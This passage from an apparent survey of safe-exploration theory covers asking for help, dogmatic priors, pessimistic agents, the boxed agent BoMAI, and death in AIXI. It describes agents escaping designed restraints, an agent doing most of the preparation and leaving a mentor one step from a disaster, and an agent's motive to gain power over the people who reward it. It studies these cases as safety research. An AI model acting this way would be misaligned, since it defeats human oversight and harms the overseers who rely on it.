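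Each delegation yields a minimum amount of information that depends on η and ε, and the agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it can't need to delegate too often. Kosoy measures regret as the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value at the first step, and considers what happens as γ approaches 1. With suitable settings, and for γ close enough to 1, this gap is at most a constant times

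[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions and t̄ measures how costly non-fatal errors can be. The number of delegations is of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the agent looks about 10,000 times further ahead, its guaranteed gap shrinks by a factor of ten, and it delegates about ten times as often. The settings depend on γ, so a designer who wants a more patient agent has to set it up differently from the start.

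Kosoy's result relies heavily on the prior and the adviser. The true environment and the adviser's true habits must be among the N hypotheses, which start with equal weights. Under a dogmatic prior, the true hypothesis might start with a weight below the threshold η, and the agent could drop it at once. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound, so the method doesn't extend to AIXI's infinite class as it stands. The adviser must never enter a trap, but the agent learns to act almost optimally even if the adviser rarely does.

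### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask a mentor about every state it meets. A surgical robot never sees exactly the same situation twice, so it also has to judge when an earlier answer still applies. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) began with an agent that aims only to avoid irreparable errors. Its payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximise the product of these payoffs while limiting how often it asks the mentor.

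*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) extended this to agents that also want reward. Its setting allows infinitely many states and permanent traps, with no resets. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then act independently. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, all the lost reward therefore counts. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help can go to zero as T grows. They believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states.

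The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks for help. This works only if what the mentor would do in one state is almost as good in a similar one, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Formally, for some fixed L and any states s and s′, the payoff in s from the mentor's action for s′ differs from the payoff there from the mentor's action for s by at most L times the distance between the states.

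They then show that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The agent never observes its payoffs, so the same bound holds for all payoffs that meet the assumption. These can include payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states, so the result extends from avoiding disasters to collecting reward.

Up to constant factors, the agent asks for help on at most a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps, where n is the number of dimensions in which states can differ.

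| Dimensions n | Over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 20 | 72% | 52% |

With 20 dimensions, the agent may still ask about half the time after a trillion steps, so the guarantee is useful mainly when a few numbers can describe what matters about a situation.

Plaut and colleagues assume no prior over environments, but the agent must still start with a class of possible mentor policies that is simple enough to learn and contains the true one, and with a way to measure how similar two states are. A bad measure of similarity can do the same kind of harm as a bad prior. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will treat a dangerous case as familiar and won't ask the mentor. Without local generalisation, no algorithm can reliably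 avoid catastrophe, even if the class of possible mentor policies is simple.

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best attainable value. If the mentor always pulls arm A, an agent that does the same has no regret by this measure, whether arm B gives a reward of 0.9 or leads to hell.

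## 2015 to 2026: choosing a prior in order to shape behaviour

Agents that ask for help depend on the quality of their mentor. The designer also chooses the agent's prior. Since a prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, the designer might hope to find a prior that makes it behave well.

### What Bayes optimality tells a designer

For the same reason, someone who knows that an agent is Bayes-optimal for a universal prior can predict almost nothing about how it will act unless they also know its beliefs.

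They can't work out the beliefs from the agent's behaviour, because a change in what it believes can cancel a change in what it cares about. Suppose the agent counts each unit of reward in environment ν as u(ν) units. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ w(ν) · u(ν) · V(π, ν),

so only the product w(ν) · u(ν) matters. If the designer halves the prior weight of an environment and doubles the importance of reward there, the agent behaves exactly as before.

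Suppose there are two possible worlds. Arm A gives a reward of 0.3 in both, while arm B gives 0.9 in the good world and leads to hell in the bad one.

| Agent | Probability of the good world | Importance of reward in the good world | Importance of reward in the bad world | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Second | 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
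| Third | 90% | 1/9 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

All three agents stay with A. They also rank every other policy the same way, and they keep agreeing as evidence comes in, because Bayes' rule multiplies each world's term by the same ν(h) for all three. Nobody could tell from watching them that the first agent thinks B is probably fatal, while the third thinks B is probably fine but cares 81 times as much about reward in the bad world.

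AIXI has no u(ν) to adjust, since it simply adds up the rewards it receives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to maximise any continuous utility function of the whole history. (Continuous means, roughly, that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. Without this condition there may be no best policy. If acting for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t and there is no discounting, it is always better to wait one more step.)

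With such a utility function, a designer could make the agent avoid arm B without giving it a false belief. Suppose the agent considers the two worlds equally likely, but values all reward from the first pull of B onwards at a fifth of the usual amount. It then values B at 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.09 and stays with A. If it learned from a reliable message that B was harmless, it would value B at 0.18 and still stay with A, whereas an agent that avoided B only because of a dogmatic prior would switch to B.

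### A dogmatic prior as a restraint

A designer could use a dogmatic prior to restrain an agent deliberately, for example to keep a cleaning robot on the ground floor. The theorem, as Leike and Hutter stated it, requires a program that gives the robot's action after every possible history. A designer who has that program can simply run it instead of building the dogmatic agent, which would take the same actions but might at some point stop following the program.

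A designer who only wants to forbid something needs to specify less. The designer can make each environment's twin turn into hell only when the robot climbs the stairs. If the twins have weight 1 − ε, climbing is worth at most ε, by the same calculation as before. The robot then stays downstairs whenever it expects a value above ε there, and it is free to find the best way to clean. But the designer still has to describe the forbidden act precisely enough for a program to recognise it, which is hard for something as vague as "causing harm".

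This restraint depends on a belief that is usually false. The robot is almost certain that the stairs lead to hell, so its forecasts would mislead anyone who used them to decide whether the stairs were safe.

The dogma also fails when the robot expects too little reward. Let ε = 0.001, and suppose that the original prior values the upper floor at 0.8. Climbing the stairs is then worth 0.0008. If the owners punish the robot by withholding all reward, the reward it expects on the ground floor falls towards zero, and once this drops below 0.0008, the robot climbs. Nothing terrible happens upstairs, so the robot permanently stops believing the dogma. A smaller ε delays this. Setting ε to zero would make the prior non-universal, and updating it by Bayes' rule after an unpunished climb would mean dividing zero by zero.

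An accidental dogma is worse, because nobody knows which policy the agent is following or how large ε is. A long record of good behaviour shows only what the agent does while the dogma holds, though its consistent behaviour and accurate forecasts of its own rewards would make it look reliable. A single manual override or a long stretch of low reward could end the dogma, and the agent would then act on the rest of its prior, which nobody has seen it do. Testers could force an unusual action and watch for a sudden change afterwards, but the test would itself remove the dogma, and it would be dangerous if deviating really did lead to the bad outcome the prior predicts.

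### Can training correct a bad prior?

Readers of the web forum LessWrong argued about this in 2015, after Stuart Armstrong posted a summary of Leike and Hutter's result. One commenter proposed a period of pure learning, in which operators override the agent's controls and make it try many different actions. With enough training, agents with different universal priors should end up agreeing. The commenter conceded that a ridiculous prior would need an extremely long training period, so designers would still have to avoid the worst priors.

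Another commenter asked how the operators would know when the agent had explored enough. Its prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training could safely refute this, because training that never touches the sun leaves the probability of that world unchanged. Suppose the agent gives this world a probability of 40%, expects hell if it is wrong, and can get 0.3 per step by leaving the sun alone. Blowing up the sun is then worth 0.4 per step, so the agent would try it. If the probability were 20%, it would leave the sun alone.

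A small change to the dogmatic prior causes a similar problem even when every action is safe to test. In this version, each twin behaves exactly like the original until step T, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. If training ends before step T, nothing in training can distinguish the twins from the originals, so the dogma is as strong afterwards as before. The operators could refute the dogma by training past step T and having the agent depart from π once after that, but they would have to know T.

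The second commenter concluded that the right amount of exploration depends on the right prior, and that an agent with that prior would explore the right amount without being forced to. For example, two theories of physics might fit all the evidence, and an experiment to decide between them might destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is. The first commenter replied that even this agent would need a learning period, because working out what its prior implies takes time and it would start with only a rough approximation.

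They also disagreed about whether a "right" prior exists. The first commenter thought there was no single correct one. The second suggested that there might still be a right prior for a particular person, which designers could somehow extract and build in. The first pointed out that this would be ambiguous, because a change in the prior can be offset by a change in the utility function. A person's choices between the arms would not show whether they think the bad world is likely or care about it a great deal.

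Some participants preferred to set a minimum rate of exploration, since a rate might be easier to choose than a prior. But unlike a single rate, a prior can make an agent explore more after some observations than after others.

The second commenter has the stronger case that training is not a complete remedy, because making agents with all universal priors agree would require the operators to try everything, including whatever is fatal. Training can still correct an agent's false belief that an action is dangerous when people already know it is safe. The second commenter also allowed that training would be useful if someone found a class of fairly good priors that reliably become good after a known amount of it, though nobody had proposed such a class at the time.

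### Would an ordinary programming language do?

Some participants in the same discussion expected the problem to arise only with a reference machine built to cause it. If they were right, a designer could get a harmless prior by measuring program length in an ordinary language such as C++. They called this an instinct, and nobody has proved it.

A rough calculation shows why it is plausible. If the rule that punishes departures adds c bits to an environment's program, the twin has 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the original. Suppose these are the only two environments and A gives 0.3. If B gives 0.9, the agent tries it even when c is 1, because hell then has a probability of one third and B has an expected value of 0.6. If B gives 0.31, the agent tries it only when c is at least 5. In an ordinary language, the rule would probably take far more bits than that.

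But the class contains infinitely many other environments where an untried action ends badly, and infinitely many where it ends well. A proof would have to show how all their weights add up in a real language, for every action the agent might consider.

### Pessimism

A designer can also make an agent cautious by changing how it chooses actions, without changing its beliefs. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) ranks environments by posterior weight at every step and selects them in descending order until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected environments.

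The table shows what this does when arm A gives 0.3 and arm B either gives 0.9 or leads to hell.

| Probability that B leads to hell | Bayes-optimal agent | Pessimist with β = 0.8 | Pessimist with β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | A | A | A |
| 30% | B | A | A |
| 10% | B | B | A |
| 1% | B | B | B |

A Bayes-optimal agent avoids B only if it assigns hell a probability above two thirds. The pessimist avoids B whenever it assigns hell a probability above 1 − β, however large the reward from B would otherwise be. This also deals with the weakness in the earlier agent Mentee, which pulled B when it assigned hell a probability of 50%.

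A pessimist might never learn anything new on its own, so it also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one possible mentor policy at random from its posterior, and calculates the value X of that policy in that environment. The mentor chooses the action if X exceeds the agent's own worst-case value Y by more than a random positive amount Z, or if Y is zero. For example, suppose that Y is 0.3 and the agent draws the good environment and a mentor policy that pulls B, so X is 0.9. X exceeds Y by 0.6, so if Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks for help with probability 30%.

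Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The proof assumes that discounting is geometric, that the agent gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive level. Because of the last assumption, from some point on the agent always has an option with a worst-case value above zero.

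### Why pessimists respect precedent

Their safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the agent's next action. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E, meaning that either the mentor causes E first or E never happens.

The proof uses another hostile twin, an environment μ_E that is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent's class contains all environments that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, so it also contains μ_E as long as checking for E takes little enough of both.

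Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. As with the dogmatic prior, the probability that the posterior weight of μ ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. So μ_E probably keeps a weight above 1 − β if β is close enough to 1. Whenever it does, the agent must include μ_E among the environments it considers, because those it leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent prefers any option with a positive worst-case value and defers to the mentor if there is none.

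The probability that the agent itself causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β)/w(μ_E).

If the prior weight of μ_E is one in a million, the designer needs β = 0.99999999 to keep this probability to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with more weight on μ_E. If that raised the weight to 1%, β = 0.9999 would be enough.

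The pessimist and the dogmatic agent both hold back because of an environment that fits all the evidence and punishes one kind of action forever. But the designer of a dogmatic agent has to choose what to punish and give the punishing environments most of the weight. The pessimist's class already contains a twin for every event within the limits, so its designer doesn't have to describe the disaster or even think of it. Each twin needs only a little weight, so the agent can have accurate probabilities.

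A single unpunished departure from its rule frees a dogmatic agent from that rule completely. But if the mentor pulls arm B and nothing bad happens, the pessimist discards only the twins that punish pulling B, and keeps those that punish everything else it has never seen. When it expects too little reward, a dogmatic agent breaks its rule, whereas the pessimist asks the mentor.

Still, no choice of β covers every event. The weights of the infinitely many twins add up to at most 1, so most twins have less weight than 1 − β. Events that take longer to describe generally have twins with less weight. The designer also can't calculate the limit for a particular disaster without knowing μ. And the agent avoids new good things along with new bad ones. If B really gives 0.9 and the mentor never pulls it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either, and it loses as much as a dogmatic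 agent.

The agent does more than imitate its mentor, though. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives 1 and an action that gives 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. An observer trying to tell whether the agent's choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will, with probability 1, eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased.

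That moment is an event that has never happened before, so if β is close to 1, the agent will probably avoid the action that brings it about. The mentor therefore probably takes that action, with an ordinary toss of the coin. The theorem restricts only the last step towards an event, so an agent could do most of the preparation and leave an unsuspecting mentor to take that step. Anyone who trusts the mentor not to cause a disaster must therefore also trust them to notice when the agent has left it one step away.

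It is an open question how much better a strongly pessimistic agent would do than a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people fail to use patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They "hesitantly" answer that this happens very often, and describe the argument as informal.

### BoMAI: an agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, address a more specific danger, which is that an agent that maximises reward over a long future has a reason to gain power over the people who provide the reward. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends if the operator leaves the room, so by the time the agent could affect anything outside, it has already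 received all the reward from that episode.

BoMAI plans with the single most probable environment in its posterior. A human mentor chooses all the actions in some episodes, and is more likely to do so when the agent expects to learn more from it. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

The remaining danger is that the agent has a false belief about where its reward comes from. One model might predict that reward depends only on events in the room. Another might have made the same predictions so far but also allow events outside the room to affect the reward. An agent that planned with the second model could have a reason to influence the outside world through the operator.

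BoMAI's prior is designed to favour the first kind of model, which the paper calls benign, by giving a model less weight the more memory it needs to run. Suppose each extra unit of memory halves the weight, and the second of two otherwise equal models needs ten more units to keep track of the outside world. The odds against the second model are then 1,024 to 1. If both models predict everything in the room equally well, experience never changes those odds. A dogmatic agent stays wrong forever for the same reason, but BoMAI's prior is meant to favour a true model.

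Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will plan only with benign models from some episode onwards, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. They assume that any dangerous model that predicts well enough needs more memory than the true environment. As evidence, they report that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks. This is weak support for a claim about models of the whole outside world, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

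BoMAI's designer has to provide a sealed room, a mentor and a strong enough penalty, but doesn't have to write out a policy or a list of disasters. A very strong penalty also favours cruder models that need less memory over the true environment, so the agent may need more experience before it plans well. The guarantee holds only in the limit. For the time before that, the paper offers an informal argument that the agent should learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

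The operator could also reward a wrong answer because it is convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept this risk because people can correct such mistakes by trial and error, as long as the agent has no goals outside the room.

### When probabilities add up to less than 1

AIXI already has some unintended caution built in. Its class must include environments whose probabilities sum to less than 1, because no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

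They prove that for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives reward 0 forever. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore as bad as hell. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. Here, adding a constant can change them, because death still counts as 0. Suppose arm A gives 0.3, and the first pull of arm B is fatal half the time and otherwise leads to 0.9 forever. A third action, C, is always fatal.

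| Reward scale | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | B |
| (1 + r)/2 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0 | A |
| r − 1 | −0.70 | −0.05 | 0 | C |

A designer could use the scale to set how strongly the agent avoids death. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent with negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, because it would shut itself down once it became capable enough. They add that such an agent would itself be a risk.

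The scale is much simpler to specify than a dogma, but it guarantees much less. It affects only the agent's attitude to its own death, and the agent may badly misjudge the risk of dying. Each time the agent survives a step, it shifts weight from environments where it could have died at that step to those where it couldn't. If an action has a 10% chance of killing the agent, surviving it 20 times cuts the odds the agent gives to that danger about eightfold, though the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk from its own actions goes to zero in every computable environment, however dangerous. But AIXI can believe forever that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. So it loses its caution about risks it keeps taking and, like a dogmatic agent, can keep a false fear of those it avoids.

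Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and propose treating it instead as ignorance about what comes next. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so each environment stands for a set of probability distributions. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1. In this case it equals the policy's lowest expected utility over the set.

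If the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the worst continuation is no reward forever, and the result is AIXI's ordinary value. The two readings differ when the lowest reward isn't 0. In the table above, if r can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst continuation gives 0.5 on the second scale and −1 on the third. Arm B is then worth 0.725 and −0.55 on those scales, and it is the best choice on all three scales.

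An agent that interprets the end of its predictions as ignorance can also take more risks than one that interprets it as death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, with the rewards halved here, arm A gives 0.5, and each pull of arm B either gives 1 or ends the predictions, with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, always pulling B is worth 1/3 if the end means death, so A is better. If the end means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 0.5, always pulling B is worth 2/3, so B is better.

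Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, this agent assumes the worst, but only about the probability that its environments leave unassigned. An environment whose probabilities add up to 1 leaves none unassigned, even if it is wrong, so the method doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior made of such environments, or guarantee that the agent will avoid any particular event. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance doesn't justify pessimism, and that a designer might instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solomonoff's method, for example, spreads the missing probability over the outcomes that an environment predicts, in proportion to their probabilities. Arm B in the table would then be worth 0.9, as if it carried no danger.
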